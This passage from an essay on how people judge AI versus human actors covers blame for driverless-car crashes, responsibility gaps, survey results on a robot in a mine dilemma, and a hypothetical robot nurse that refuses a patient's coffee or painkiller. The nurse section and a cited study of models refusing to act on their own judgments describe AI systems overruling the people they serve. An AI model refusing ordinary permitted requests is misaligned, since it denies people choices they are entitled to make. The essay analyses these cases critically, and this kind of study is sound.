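Some of the gap may come from sympathy for humans. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) describes research by Hong in which people blamed AI drivers more than human drivers for the same accidents, especially when the harm was greater. One proposed explanation is that people identify with the human driver and are somewhat forgiving. GPT-4's exaggerated gap in the supermarket crash likewise came entirely from blaming the human driver less than people did. A model could therefore become even-handed by blaming the car less or the driver more, and the goal of equal treatment alone doesn't determine which is right.

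### Who escapes the blame?

Blame puts pressure on a machine's makers only if it is directed at them. Stuart and Kneer worry that people who blame a robot may shift blame away from its owners, users and designers, who then become less accountable. Many philosophers also consider it absurd to blame a robot at all. On Miranda Fricker's account, for example, the main aim of blaming someone to their face is to make them feel sorry for what they did, which a driverless car presumably can't do.

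Blaming the humans instead isn't always fair either. If a machine makes its own decisions, its owner and programmers may not have intended the harm, known it would happen or controlled the machine at the time. Some philosophers conclude that nobody is responsible in such cases, which they call a responsibility gap. Leveringhaus replies that someone who knowingly takes a risk by using an AI is responsible for the resulting harm.

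Stuart and Kneer asked 513 people to judge a human, a group or an AI-driven robot that knowingly risked causing serious harm. In some versions the harm happened and in others it didn't. People judged the three actors fairly similarly, but they blamed the robot *less* when the harm happened than when it didn't. Stuart and Kneer suggest that people sense the danger of letting the responsible humans escape blame. The experiment measured blame only for the actor itself, so it can't show whether people blamed the robot's designers instead.

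This matters for how a chatbot should answer when someone asks who was to blame for a crash. Answering "the car" rather than "the car's manufacturer" could leave the company out of the discussion. Chu and colleagues' blame question covered the system and its manufacturer together, so both answers would get the same score.

### Do machines have different duties?

If some duties and permissions depend on being human, the same act could be right for one actor and wrong for the other. For example, a lifeguard may be forgiven for saving her own child first, but a rescue robot has no children, so that excuse would not apply to it.

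In *The Hard Problem of AI Alignment* (2025), Markus Kneer and Juri Viehoff use the term "value forks" for differences between what people expect of humans and of machines. Chen and Xie summarise their main result in *The Alignment Target Problem* (2026), writing that when resources are scarce, people are more likely to say that an AI should choose fairness over the greatest total benefit than to say the same of a human. Chen and Xie also cite studies of sacrificial dilemmas in which people expected AI, more often than humans, to save the greater number. The direction of the fork therefore seems to depend on the situation, and a model can't reproduce it by learning one rule for machines.

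Chen and Xie argue that value forks rest on "a shaky premise", that people can judge a machine's conduct apart from the human choices that shaped it. If people thought about a robot's designers, the fork might shrink or disappear. People might also judge the designers by a third standard. A repairman has to decide in an emergency, but a programmer can foresee the situation and has time to think, so people may expect more of the programmer.

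To test this, Chen and Xie gave the mine story to 1,002 American adults in August 2025. Each participant read one of four versions and said whether it was permissible to switch the train towards the single miner, and whether the actor should do it. In the fourth version, the questions were about the engineers' decision to program the robot to switch the train.

| Who participants judged | Permissible | Should do it |
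|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Repair robot, with a mention of the engineers who programmed it | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Chen and Xie found no detectable difference between the repairman and the robot when the story left out the engineers. A modest difference could still exist, since the 95% confidence interval for the 5.6-point gap in the last column runs from about 2 points lower for the robot to 13 points higher. Mentioning the engineers lowered approval of the robot's action by 9 to 10 points, and Chen and Xie conclude that people apply stricter moral rules when they can see the human design behind a machine. The evidence for a difference between the repairman and the programmed robot is weaker, because participants were not significantly more likely to say that he should switch the train than that the robot should.

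Mentioning the engineers opened a 9.3-point gap in permissibility between the repairman and the robot (p = .027), where there had been no clear gap before. The experiment therefore doesn't show that thinking about designers removes a gap, and if anything it shows the reverse, although the evidence is only moderate given how many comparisons the paper makes. The experiment also didn't measure blame, which is where the inaction asymmetry usually appears. The results suggest that people's standard for robots depends on whether the story reminds them that someone built the robot. A researcher who wants a model to match "the human standard for robots" therefore has to choose which version of the story to take it from.

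Chen and Xie suggest two possible reasons for the stricter judgments. People may accept a sacrifice in a single emergency but object to making it a rule for every future case, or they may object to giving a machine such a decision at all. In their written explanations, 7.6% of participants who judged the robot raised the second objection, compared with 12.4% when the story mentioned the robot's programmers. A language model sorted the explanations into themes, and Chen and Xie treat this analysis as exploratory.

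The story didn't say whether the engineers wrote explicit rules or trained the robot on data. Chen and Xie think people may judge explicit rules more strictly because such rules seem more deliberate. If so, people might be more lenient towards the makers of a robot that runs on a language model, although the makers still chose to put the model in charge.

### A robot nurse refuses a request

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to guide a robot nurse. An older patient with high blood pressure asks for a second cup of coffee, against his doctor's advice. Later he asks for a double dose of a strong painkiller, which could stop his breathing. People may well object more if a robot refuses him than if a human nurse does, since, as described earlier, they accept a human nurse forcing medication on a patient but object when a machine does the same.

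The invented numbers below show how acceptable it is to refuse each request, from 0 to 100. The robot refuses if its model's rating is at least 50 and otherwise does what the patient asks.

| Who rates the refusal | Coffee | Double dose | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, judging a human nurse | 60 | 85 | |
| People, judging a robot nurse | 40 | 65 | |
| Model that ignores the actor | 60 | 85 | Refuses both |
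| Model that copies people's gap | 40 | 65 | Serves the coffee, refuses the dose |
| Model that doubles people's gap | 20 | 45 | Gives him both |

The model that ignores whether the actor is a robot or a human makes the robot overrule the patient about his coffee, which people would accept from a human nurse but not from a robot. Whether that is a mistake depends on people's reasons. They might think that a nurse, unlike a robot, can notice how much the coffee means to him and change her mind if he explains. In that case the robot should give way, and the model has missed a relevant difference. But if people simply dislike being told what to do by a machine, copying their judgment means that, because of a prejudice, the patient gets a coffee that is bad for him.

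Exaggerating the gap is dangerous in either case. In this example, people agree that a robot should refuse the double dose, but the model with twice their gap hands it over. The average error is 20 points for both requests, but it changes the robot's action only for the double dose, because there it takes the rating below 50.

The hospital also has to consider that its robots' decisions can amount to a rule. A nurse who refuses one cup of coffee is using her discretion, but if the same model runs a thousand robots, they may refuse every patient in similar circumstances. People who object to standing rules may judge the hospital more harshly than they would judge the nurse. Instead of refusing, the robot could fetch a human nurse, which would also satisfy people who don't want a machine to decide. That seems sensible for the painkiller, but a robot that fetched a nurse for every cup of coffee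 wouldn't save the hospital much work.

### Predicting people and guiding a robot

The hospital could use the model for two jobs. One is to predict, before the hospital buys the robots, how people will react if a robot refuses to serve coffee. The right prediction is 40, whether or not people's reasons are good. A prediction of 60, which ignores that the actor is a robot, would hide a likely source of complaints, and a prediction of 20 might lead the hospital to reject robots that people would tolerate. For this job, the model should reproduce people's prejudices along with the rest of their judgments.

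Deciding what the robot should do is harder, because an accurate forecast of public opinion doesn't show that the public is right. The philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examine three ways of giving AI moral guidance: collecting many people's judgments, training on human feedback, and training on written principles. They argue that none of these provides enough justification or political legitimacy for an AI's answers where people reasonably disagree, according to *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment*, a summary by their research group, MINT. The robot nurse is plausibly such a case. An average of 40 could mean that everyone mildly objects to the refusal, or that 60% firmly reject it and the rest fully accept it.

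The forecast is still relevant to the decision. If refusing would make the patient distrust the robot and stop telling it about his symptoms, that is a reason to serve the coffee, even if his distrust is unfair. The model should weigh this along with his blood pressure and his right to make his own choices.

A model's moral ratings may not predict what it will do. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* found that models systematically refused to act on their own judgments of patients' responsibility when allocating scarce medical resources. They insisted on a fair procedure instead, more strongly after extended reasoning. A model might similarly rate a robot's refusal as unacceptable and still refuse when it controls the robot. Researchers who want to know how a model-controlled robot will treat patients therefore need to test the model's choices as well as its ratings.

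Given Kneer and Viehoff's finding about scarce resources, the models' preference for fairness may even be closer to what people want from an AI than to what they want from a human doctor. This is speculative, because fairness meant disregarding patients' responsibility for their illness in one study and giving up some total benefit in the other.
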